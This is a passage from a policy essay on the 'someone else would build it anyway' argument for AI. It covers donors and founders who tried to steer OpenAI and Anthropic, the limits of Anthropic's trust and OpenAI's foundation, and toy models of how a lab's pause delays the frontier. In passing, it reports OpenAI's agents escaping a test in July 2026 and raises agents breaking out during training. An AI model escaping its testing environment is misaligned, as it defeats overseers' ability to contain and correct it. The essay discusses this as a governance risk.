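The fourth premise also includes the claim that AI has no substitute. Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They think the same is true of nearly every job, and that companies that use AI to help their workers will therefore lose to companies that use it to replace them.

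Drago answers that people can create a substitute where none exists. Renewable energy was once far too expensive to compete with coal, and governments subsidised it until it became cheap. He wants a similar effort for AI that helps people work, such as a personal model trained on its user's knowledge, or powerful tools for narrow scientific problems. His own company, Workshop Labs, builds the personal kind, so he too has a commercial interest in the future he promotes. His claim that such tools are more useful than autonomous agents has become harder to defend since 2025, as AI has taken over most of the code-writing at Anthropic. He admits that his plan is speculative.

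Whether companies can replace workers is a different question from whether they will build a system that nobody can control. Grace points out that there is no economic pressure to build a machine that its maker expects to be a disaster. People everywhere avoid eating sand without any treaty, because they know it would do them no good. If the people in charge of AI became convinced that some type of system would probably kill them, most would need no further reason not to build it. But they disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic of them can go ahead.

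### What the argument concedes

Barnett and colleagues write that attempts to steer technology "will only delay the inevitable", and that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Their conclusion concerns the final outcome, so of the four ways to change a trajectory, it rules out prevention but leaves open delay, the choice of builder and the safeguards.

To someone who expects AI to be dangerous, when and how it arrives may matter far more than whether it does. A driver who has to stop can do so by braking or by hitting a wall. Even a one-year delay gives eight billion people another year to do something useful, and governments and public opinion can change a great deal in that time. Grace thinks many people nonetheless reason as though a temporary delay were worth nothing.

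Barnett and colleagues oppose delay because they expect the benefits of automation to far outweigh the costs. That is a judgement about values and risks, which inevitability doesn't support. Yet in an earlier article quoted by Drago, Barnett put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. The founders of Mechanize expect taxes, investments and welfare to support people who can't earn a living. If people will depend on that support, the date matters, because a country that hasn't yet arranged it would be better off if automation came later.

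Other critics attack the determinism itself, for example by arguing that history depends on a few people at decisive moments. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. A different officer might have helped to start a nuclear war. One person's decision can therefore matter immensely, but Petrov was deciding about the use of weapons that two superpowers had built decades earlier, and he could not have undone their invention. His case is evidence that people can change how safely a technology is used, which Barnett and colleagues needn't deny.

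Another reply is that the essay treats humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. People could build better ways to make decisions together, perhaps with the help of AI, and could then choose more deliberately which technologies to develop. But such a change might take a century, and the AI in question might arrive within a decade or two. Still, each year of delay would give people more time to build institutions that could delay it further.

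### Putting numbers on replaceability

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the word "anyway". Suppose a lab could finish a dangerous system now. If it abstains, somebody else builds the same system with probability q after a delay of D years, and otherwise nobody builds it for the next T years. The average time without the system over those T years is then

qD + (1 − q)T

These numbers are invented for illustration. Let D be 1 year and T be 20 years, and suppose the lab's own version would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The last two columns show the risk if the lab abstains and the other builder's version is equally safe (10%) or less safe (15%).

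| q | Chance that nobody builds it in 20 years | Average time without it | Risk, other builder equally safe | Risk, other builder less safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10.5 years | 5% | 7.5% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 1.95 years | 9.5% | 14.25% |
| 1 | 0% | 1 year | 10% | 15% |

If the chance that another builder replaces the lab (q) is 0.5, abstaining is clearly the safer choice, even if the other builder is careless. At q = 0.95, replacement is almost certain, but more than half of the average delay from abstaining comes from the 5% chance that nobody replaces the lab. Anyone who treats "very probably" as "inevitably" therefore leaves out more than half of the benefit of abstaining, measured by average delay.

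At q = 1, the system gets built even if the lab abstains, but it arrives a year later, from another builder with its own safeguards. Whether abstaining makes the world safer depends on how people use the year. If they cut the risk by a fifth, abstaining helps when the other builder is as safe as the lab, because the risk falls from 10% to 8%. A less safe builder's risk falls only from 15% to 12%, which is still above the 10% risk if the lab had gone ahead. People would have to cut that builder's risk by more than a third for abstaining to help.

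For a lab with close rivals, D is more likely to be three months than a year. That shrinks the gain from delay, but the effect of changing the builder stays the same, so a lab that is really more careful than its rivals has a stronger case for going ahead the closer they are. (A lab that only thinks it is more careful has the same case on paper.)

The calculation can be badly misleading because it treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. Suppose five labs would finish the same system at three-month intervals, and nobody else could finish it until five years after the first lab. Each lab can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would delay the system by three months at most. But if all five withdrew, the delay would be five years, so it would be wrong to conclude that the group is powerless.

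Assuming that the capabilities will arrive anyway is also the opposite of the correction for the unilateralist's curse, which is to judge a step as if everyone else will hold back. A lab that assumes a rival will act doesn't consider why the rival hasn't acted yet.

### "Someone else would do it"

As a forecast, the argument is fairly convincing about the next model from a leading American lab, because others are only months behind. It is much less convincing about steps that depend on people who are hard to replace or on money given without hope of profit. Drago mentions a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta and reportedly accepted only after the company added another half billion. Companies don't pay such sums for people they can easily replace, although Meta may have been paying mostly to get the work done sooner.

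The Mechanize essay ends with a recruitment notice. Drago compares the writers to Marx, who thought revolution was inevitable and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. Barnett and colleagues don't quite contradict themselves, since they ask engineers to hasten automation, not to make it possible. But that implies engineers can also delay automation by declining to join.

The forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) credits the writer Vernor Vinge with noticing that people who believe human-level AI is inevitable feel immense pressure to build it first. Legislators who believe the forecast can help fulfil it too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, where industry witnesses often presented its development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman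 AI might be only a couple of years away. He would have had a vote on any Senate bill to pause development, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

The phrase is even weaker as a moral excuse. Everyone dies eventually, but nobody accepts this as a defence of murder, even though murder only changes when the victim dies. Drago compares "the incentives made me do it" with "I was just following orders". The comparison is harsh, since most engineers at AI companies believe their work will do good, but it is right about the main problem. If everyone involved can plead that someone else would have taken their place, nobody is responsible for a harm they all caused together.

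A consequentialist might answer that a fully replaceable person does no extra harm. Even if that is true, it removes only one objection to taking part and gives no reason to do so. Barnett and colleagues do have a reason, because they think full automation will be good. With that reason, they don't need inevitability as an excuse. If they are wrong about the benefits, inevitability is no reason to hurry.

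Somebody who joins to displace a worse builder has a better defence, because they claim to change who builds the system and how safely, rather than to make no difference. In the example with q = 1, the lab that goes ahead keeps the risk at 10% instead of 15%. But the defence fails if the lab is no safer than the one it displaces, or if its arrival makes everyone else go faster.

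## Funding or founding a lab in order to steer it

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. That December the two men helped launch OpenAI as a nonprofit lab. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

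Donors, investors and researchers who fear AI have acted on similar reasoning several times since. They hope to learn what new models can do months before the public sees them, while there is still time to fix the faults. A careful lab with a leading model may also set norms, because customers, officials and rivals watch leading labs. It can also advise on policy, since governments consult the companies that build frontier models.

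But an entrant also adds money, talent and competition to the race it wants to make safer, and it gives up some of its freedom to criticise. For entry to beat staying out, all of these things have to be true:

1. The entrant is really more careful than the people it competes with, and remains so when caution gets expensive.
2. It changes decisions that would otherwise have gone differently.
3. Its influence lasts until the most important decisions, which may come years after it put in its money.
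4. Rivals copy its safety practices, and not just its technical advances.
5. The good it does through safeguards outweighs the harm it does by speeding things up.

### What the backers wanted

Musk wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, and he was one of its main early donors. He left its board in early 2018, after a little over two years. OpenAI said then that his departure would remove a future conflict of interest as his car company, Tesla, did more work on AI. It later said he had also asked for majority ownership and to be chief executive. A donor to a nonprofit owns no part of it, so after leaving the board he could only complain or sue, and he did both. In 2023 he founded xAI as another counterweight.

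Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, set out its aims in much more detail in *OpenAI general support* (2017), which explains its grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money.

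Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risk. That was a very good forecast. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for research on alignment, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

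Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, then a researcher there, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI as an outsider would, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He thought the sum was still too small to matter much to OpenAI, and that the lab was really getting an endorsement. If he was right, the money probably did little to speed up AI. The endorsement may have done more, by reassuring people who worried about AI that OpenAI was a respectable place to work, though nobody has measured that effect.

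Open Philanthropy, whose seat on OpenAI's board lasted only a few years, had said it would later ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. A reply in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, from someone who seems to have known the arrangement well, answers only in general terms. It says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. The same discussion describes Altman as pleased to have Open Philanthropy on board but untroubled if it declined. That suggests weak leverage, since a lab that can do without a donor's money has little reason to fear losing it.

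Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about AI, invested rather than donated. He put money into DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, and *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists him among the first to back Anthropic. Presumably he too wanted to know the founders and have them listen to him. But an early shareholder's formal say in a company ends if the company is sold, as DeepMind was, and shrinks if it keeps raising money, as Anthropic has.

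Anthropic's founders had tried to steer OpenAI from the inside. Amodei was its vice president for research, and according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he wrote most of the charter that commits the lab to developing powerful AI safely. But according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), he and his colleagues came to believe that OpenAI under Altman wasn't on a safe path. They left, and started Anthropic in 2021. If Amodei couldn't steer the lab as a senior executive, a donor with one board seat was unlikely to.

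Anthropic's founders wanted a lab that could do safety research on frontier models and draw rivals into a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that both aims require commercial success, because frontier models are expensive and rivals would have little reason to copy a failing company. The seven founders have kept far more control than any outside backer. After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, they still had just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters.

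Three of the four biggest American labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and what is now SpaceXAI) were founded at least partly as correctives to an existing lab. In each case the older lab carried on, so the new one added a competitor. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, more competitors usually mean more danger.

### Whether they sped up the race

Critics argue that people who feared AI ended up accelerating its development. They say some of these people scaled up OpenAI's early language models, helped to invent the training method that made such models useful, and then founded another competitor. Karnofsky agrees that faster progress is a drawback, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

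Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3, finished in 2020, had 175 billion, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a history of OpenAI, reports that some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer that Microsoft was about to supply. At the time, doctoral students at the best universities considered ten chips a luxury. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, to gain time to make it safe.

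In January 2020 four future founders of Anthropic, including Amodei, also published a paper on scaling laws. It showed that a language model's performance improves predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. This was valuable science, but it also gave every competitor reason to think that a bigger investment would probably produce a better model.

Building a lead in order to use it for safety depends on keeping control of the lab. By the end of 2020 Amodei and his colleagues were leaving OpenAI, and the lead stayed there under the leaders they had stopped trusting.

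The training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Amodei, Paul Christiano and others described in a 2017 paper. People compare pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour, a second program learns to predict which clip they will prefer, and the first program learns to behave in ways the second predicts they will prefer. The researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to move and a program to play Atari games, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

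Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research, because it lets people convey a goal that they can't write down exactly. But it also gets a text predictor to follow instructions, and so it helped to turn the GPT models into products. One defence of the work is that any company hoping to sell a chatbot would have had to find some way to make it behave acceptably. That may be true, but if others would soon have found an equally good method, the inventors can't claim much credit for making chatbots safer, just as they can't be blamed much for speeding up AI development.

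Anthropic's founding also added a competitor. WGCU notes that Anthropic launched its Claude models in early 2023, only months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and that the two companies have been closely matched ever since. Anthropic is plainly a serious rival, but it is much less clear how much it has sped up OpenAI and Google, since they would have competed with each other anyway.

The best evidence, Hao's reporting, mostly counts against the usual reply that others were close behind OpenAI. In the reply's favor, Google had invented the transformer, the design on which the GPT models rest, and researchers at several companies wanted to build larger models. But their companies were slow to back them, even though OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to customers in June 2020 and rivals could see that scale worked. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing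 power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Facebook's leaders showed no interest when their own researchers asked for similar resources. Chinese companies began to put serious money into very large models only after ChatGPT.

So for about two and a half years, rich competitors were slow to copy something they had already seen work. They would probably have been even slower to take the same gamble first. This is reasonably good evidence that Amodei's team made large language models arrive sooner, but it doesn't show how much sooner. Critics who claim it was several years are guessing, and cheaper chips would have made the experiment more tempting every year. ChatGPT, which set off the main rush of investment, came after Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, although it relied on their methods.

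The other reply is that safety practices spread between labs. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. This order is consistent with rivals copying Anthropic, but they might well have written similar policies anyway. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had helped to develop the idea, and the British government had asked several companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. If labs do copy one another, they can also copy a retreat, such as Anthropic's later weakening of its pledge to pause.

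There is therefore some evidence for the second and fourth conditions on the list, and some evidence of harm under the fifth. OpenAI would very likely have existed without Open Philanthropy, because it was already more than a year old and had other large funders. Nobody has comparable evidence about what frontier AI would look like today without Anthropic, whose safety research, products and pressure on rivals all arrived together.

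### What money buys at each stage

Backers' terms have depended at least as much on when they gave as on how much.

| Backer | Sum | What the backer got |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, in OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | A board seat for a few years |
| Microsoft, in OpenAI, 2019–2024 | Over $13 billion | A capped share of future profits, but no seat on the nonprofit's board |
| Several investors, in OpenAI, late 2024 | $6.6 billion | A claim to treat the money as debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company |
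| Buyers in Anthropic's public offering, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Shares of a class with 49.9% of the votes on general matters |

The two middle rows come from Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofit accountability. They show that a large investment can buy very little formal control, but that investors can get a lot when a lab badly needs them. OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company a year after the 2024 deal, although two state attorneys general won concessions first.

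Before a lab opens, a backer can refuse to fund it, and since few other backers are available, the refusal may stop or delay the project. A backer can also ask for protections in the founding documents. Once the lab is growing, investors bargain over its structure each time it raises money, so safety-minded backers have to ask for protections then. When Anthropic closed a funding round in 2023, it wrote its trust's powers into its charter and, in the same deal, gave investors the right to elect a director.

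Once the shares trade publicly, one investor's scruples hardly matter. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reported that buyers wanted several times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, so anyone who declined to buy for reasons of conscience left those shares to another buyer. Even a large stake doesn't guarantee a vote. Amazon will hold close to 11% of the company and Alphabet nearly 10%, worth about $159 billion and $149 billion at the offering price, but both stakes are in non-voting shares.

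### Donors and data centres

In 2017 a donor could become a significant supporter of OpenAI with a grant of $10 million a year for three years. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would have spent the full $30 million OpenAI grant in about 15 hours.

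The industry's total spending is larger still. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, or roughly $2 billion a day. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest donor to AI safety, typically gave the field tens of millions of dollars a year in the early 2020s. If donors of every kind now give $1 billion a year to AI safety, which is probably an overestimate, the four companies would spend that amount in about 12 hours. Ten times as much would still be less than 1.4% of the companies' planned spending.

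Some of the $725 billion pays for ordinary cloud services, which run in the same data centres as frontier AI, but the companies still outspend donors by so much that this hardly matters. Donors can't outbid the companies for chips, and they can't slow construction by withholding money the companies don't rely on.

Donors' money goes much further on work whose main cost is salaries. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $30 million employs 100 of them for a year. That would be a large organisation for testing dangerous capabilities, studying how models deceive, or drafting legislation. Donors also have an advantage over the labs because they can fund independent work. A lab can easily afford to test its own model, but the public has less reason to believe the result, and a company is unlikely to pay for a campaign against its own plans.

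Even so, evaluators need access to the models they test, and they can get it only if the lab consents or a law requires it. Some safety research also needs more computing power than a charity can buy.

The biggest new sources of charitable money come from the labs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the nonprofit's holdings at the end of 2025, a year in which it made about $41 million in grants, or about 0.025% of its wealth. Nearly all of those grants seem to have gone to community organisations, since Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation gave 208 of them $40.5 million that year.

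The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 and has pledged $25 billion in all, but only part of the pledge is for AI safety. The pledge covers health and what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes model safety, protection for young users, and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats.

Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Forbes put each of the seven founders at roughly $20 billion at the offering price, so the pledge could be worth about $112 billion on paper. That could pay for a great deal of safety work if the founders chose to spend it that way and could sell the shares without driving down the price. But donors whose fortunes depend on a lab's success have a conflict of interest when they fund its critics, so an evaluator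 that might have to recommend delaying a Claude model, for instance, would be better off with other funders.

### What Anthropic's trust can block

Backers who want lasting control need a legal right that survives new investors. OpenAI's board had one in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that Altman was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. That right wasn't enough because the company couldn't run without its staff and its investors' money, and both groups wanted Altman back.

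Anthropic's answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. After the listing, the trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The share pays no dividends and generally carries no vote on anything else.

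The founders control most of the remaining votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that a company they own together, Founder LLC, holds another special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can outvote all outside investors combined.

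The trust can't directly stop a training run, block a release or dismiss Amodei. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023), an Anthropic spokesperson said that even at full strength the trust couldn't remove any employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either. The trust would have to act through the board. If the trustees thought a planned model too dangerous, they could replace the directors who supported it, and the new directors could then vote to stop the work or replace Amodei.

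That route depends on the trustees finding out in time. As first set up, the trust had a right to be notified of certain actions that could significantly change the company. That right didn't include the power to block those actions, and it may not cover an ordinary model launch. Anthropic said it didn't expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or normal commercial strategy, and The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) also reports that the trust won't run the company day to day. The trustees may have enough time to respond to a model that takes months to train, but they almost certainly won't if agents escape a test over a weekend.

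The trust may also lack a majority of sitting directors even when it is entitled to fill most of the board's seats. Kingston, a business ethics professor, traced the appointments in a comment on the forum LessWrong. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority. In May one of the directors stepped down, which by Kingston's count left three appointed by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The trust can fill its vacancies, but until it does, it may be unable to outvote the stockholders' directors.

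Much depends on who the trustees are. The first five included Christiano, who had helped invent training from human feedback and then founded a centre for alignment research. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, joined in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him with specialists in global health, foreign policy and law. Kingston worries that the trustees now know more about foreign policy and economic disruption than about losing control of AI, though he notes that Bernanke has endorsed a book warning of that danger. The worry seems justified, because trustees can't easily overrule a confident management on a technical danger that none of them has studied.

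Stockholders may also be able to change the trust. The 2023 arrangement allowed a large enough supermajority of them to alter its powers without the trustees' consent, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes as a kind of failsafe. If that rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards the total, outside investors can't weaken the trust without the founders' help, but the trust has less protection if founders and investors agree to weaken it.

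Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against shareholders' returns. The company warns investors in its prospectus that it could delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that mission, though the law doesn't require it to. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if the trust's special share passed to someone indifferent to the mission.

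### What OpenAI's foundation can block

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has more direct power. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the change, acknowledges that the foundation can approve or reject safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model. Only the foundation can appoint or remove the company's directors, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

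| Power | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and remove directors | A majority of seats | All seats |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Only through the board | Only through the board |
| Halt a model's release | Only through the board | Directly |
| Share in the company's profits | None | A stake of about 26% |

On paper, the foundation can stop a dangerous release more easily than Anthropic's trust can. But it is less independent of the company. The conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors who don't also sit on the company's board, including the chair of its safety and security committee. The other directors can serve on both boards. If they do, largely the same people will approve a release for the company and review it for the nonprofit.

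The foundation also stands to lose money if it halts a profitable model, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. It could reduce this conflict of interest by selling some of them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special Class N share would let the foundation control the board even if it sold its entire stake. Bracy also wants the US securities regulator to intervene.

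The agreements do restrict the profit motive in decisions about safety or security, where directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of the concessions, because it forbids directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests in those decisions. Anthropic's directors, by comparison, are expected to balance such interests against the company's mission.

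But a director who sincerely thinks that a risky model will help humanity can still approve it under this rule. The unilateralist's curse arises from this kind of honest misjudgment, and taking money out of the decision doesn't correct it. OpenAI has also made the mission statement in its tax filings less specific. It used to refer to AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the filing for 2024 leaves out "safely".

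Most of the foundation's known powers concern release, but the danger may come before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026. The foundation could presumably treat a training run or an internal test as a safety and security decision and refuse to approve it. But it would need to know about the danger beforehand, and its directors would have to be willing to stop work that the company's revenue depends on.

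The attorneys general can help hold OpenAI to its promises, and the company must give Delaware's advance notice of significant governance changes. Anthropic made no comparable agreement with the two states when it created its trust, so its governance depends more on its charter and the people it chose. Neither company's overseers have any authority over the other company, Google or a lab in China. A trustee or director deciding whether to stop a model therefore also has to guess what the company's rivals will do in the meantime.

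## What one lab's pause does to the frontier

When a board stops an AI model or a chief executive postpones one, the delay to the capability itself depends mostly on how far behind the next lab is. A toy model with invented numbers shows why, tracking only the date any lab first reaches some dangerous capability.

Suppose the leading lab is about to get there and the runner-up will follow L weeks later. The leader pauses for d weeks, and nobody else changes their plans. The capability then arrives as soon as either lab finishes, so

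delay to the frontier = the smaller of d and L

If the leading lab is seven weeks ahead, a six-week pause delays the frontier by six weeks, and that lab still gets there first. A six-month pause delays the frontier by only seven weeks, because the runner-up gets there seven weeks after the leader would have, and the former leader follows 19 weeks later. A pause by a lab that is behind doesn't delay the frontier.

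If several labs pause, the frontier advances on the earliest of their new finish dates. In this table, lab A would finish now, lab B in 7 weeks and lab C in 20.

| Who pauses | First to arrive | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| A for 6 weeks | A | 6 weeks |
| A for 26 weeks | B | 7 weeks |
| B for 26 weeks | A | None |
| A for 26 weeks, B for 6 | B | 13 weeks |
| A and B for 26 weeks each | C | 20 weeks |
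| All three for 26 weeks | A | 26 weeks |

If the leading lab, A, keeps working, a pause by second-place B doesn't delay the frontier. But if A takes a long pause, even a six-week pause by B increases the delay from seven weeks to 13. So a second-place lab can truthfully say that its own pause won't delay the frontier only if the leader pauses for no longer than its lead.

While it lasts, a pause by any lab, even the one in last place, lowers the risk that the lab's own agents will break out during training or that thieves will steal its weights. The date when the first lab reaches a given capability doesn't measure this benefit.

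### How rivals can change the result

Rivals may well react, so let r be the number of weeks the runner-up's date moves, positive if later and negative if earlier. The delay is then the smaller of d and L + r.

The runner-up, B, could speed up by hiring A's researchers, winning its customers, or raising money on the prospect of taking the lead. If B gains three weeks this way, A's six-week pause delays the frontier by only four weeks, and A loses its lead. The pause can't bring this capability forward, because B still has work left when A stops, but it could bring later ones forward if B keeps the extra people and money.

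A rival might also slow down, perhaps because it no longer fears being overtaken or because its own staff ask why it isn't pausing too. Companies behind the paused lab may have to slow down if they rely on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. They can't distil a model that the lab doesn't release.

If B slips by ten weeks, A's six-week pause still delays the frontier by six weeks, but its 26-week pause delays it by 17 weeks instead of seven. A pause shorter than A's lead delays the frontier by its full length without rivals' cooperation, as long as they don't speed up much, while the effect of a longer pause depends almost entirely on what rivals do.

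The paused lab may also make up some of the lost time. If its researchers keep running small experiments during a six-week pause and later recover two of those weeks, the effective delay is four weeks.

### How far apart the labs are

When Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, he said that the gap between American frontier companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On these figures, one American lab pausing alone could delay the frontier by a few months at most. If all the American labs paused and Chinese companies didn't react, the delay could be perhaps 6–12 months.

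Leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so the second gap, 6–12 months, is also a rough guide to how soon a new frontier capability may be free for anyone to download.

Amodei isn't a neutral source, because a small gap between American labs makes a six-week delay look generous. But he has good reason to watch his competitors closely. His estimate also fits what happened over the summer, when officials found capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similar to those that had worried them in Anthropic's models.

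A lab's lead is how far ahead of its rivals it is, not how long it has been at the top of a ranking of models. A lab that stays three months ahead of everyone for two years is at the top that whole time, but it would still lose first place if it paused for four months. Rankings also include only models that companies have made available for testing, so they miss any model that a rival has finished and kept private.

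The same gap in capability also takes less time to close when everyone moves faster. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. If rivals have sped up as much, what was a six-month lag is now about three months.

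METR's estimate implies that a year's worth of Anthropic's earlier progress on such tasks would now take about 26 weeks, or 32 with the six-week pause. The pause therefore restores less than a quarter of the 26 weeks lost to the faster pace.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer both reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

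Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The toy model partly supports this. If a lab has no lead, its pause doesn't delay the frontier and lets another lab take first place. A lab with a large lead can delay the frontier by pausing and stay ahead. The new condition is a sensible rule for deciding when a pause will delay the frontier.

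The condition is a much weaker safeguard than the old promise. If American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will rarely have a clearly significant lead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has one. If every lab adopted the same condition, they could all be close together and think the next step too dangerous, yet still be free to take it. The condition also does not cover the risks that a lab creates by itself, such as a model escaping or being stolen, which a pause would reduce even if the lab had no lead.

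Another advantage of a fixed promise is that rivals can plan around it. If Anthropic decides whether to hold back based on a private judgement about who is ahead, a lab that would like to hold back alongside it can't rely on it to do so.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Amodei's November announcement published on techtrenches.dev, treats a promise to pause if everyone else does as no better. Its writer had described an Anthropic pledge of that kind in June as one "that never has to be kept", since some rival would always refuse. That is too sweeping, because a lab risks little by making a conditional promise, and the promise can start an agreement among labs that would all rather go slower. But it does let the most reluctant lab veto the pause, as in the spoiler case.

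Anthropic hasn't ruled out stopping alone. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is only a stated intention, as he sets no threshold for stopping and names no outside judge. The delay he announced in the same essay went further than the February policy seems to require, since Anthropic held back without claiming a large lead.

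### The pauses of 2026

The labs held back several times in 2026, at different stages of development.

| Lab | Dates | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | Release of its model Mythos |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models close to deployment |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models |
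| OpenAI | From 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | November to at least January | Pretraining of its next frontier model |

Amodei wrote on X in October, in a post quoted by techtrenches.dev, that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. The company had already trained the model, so the wait delayed only public access.

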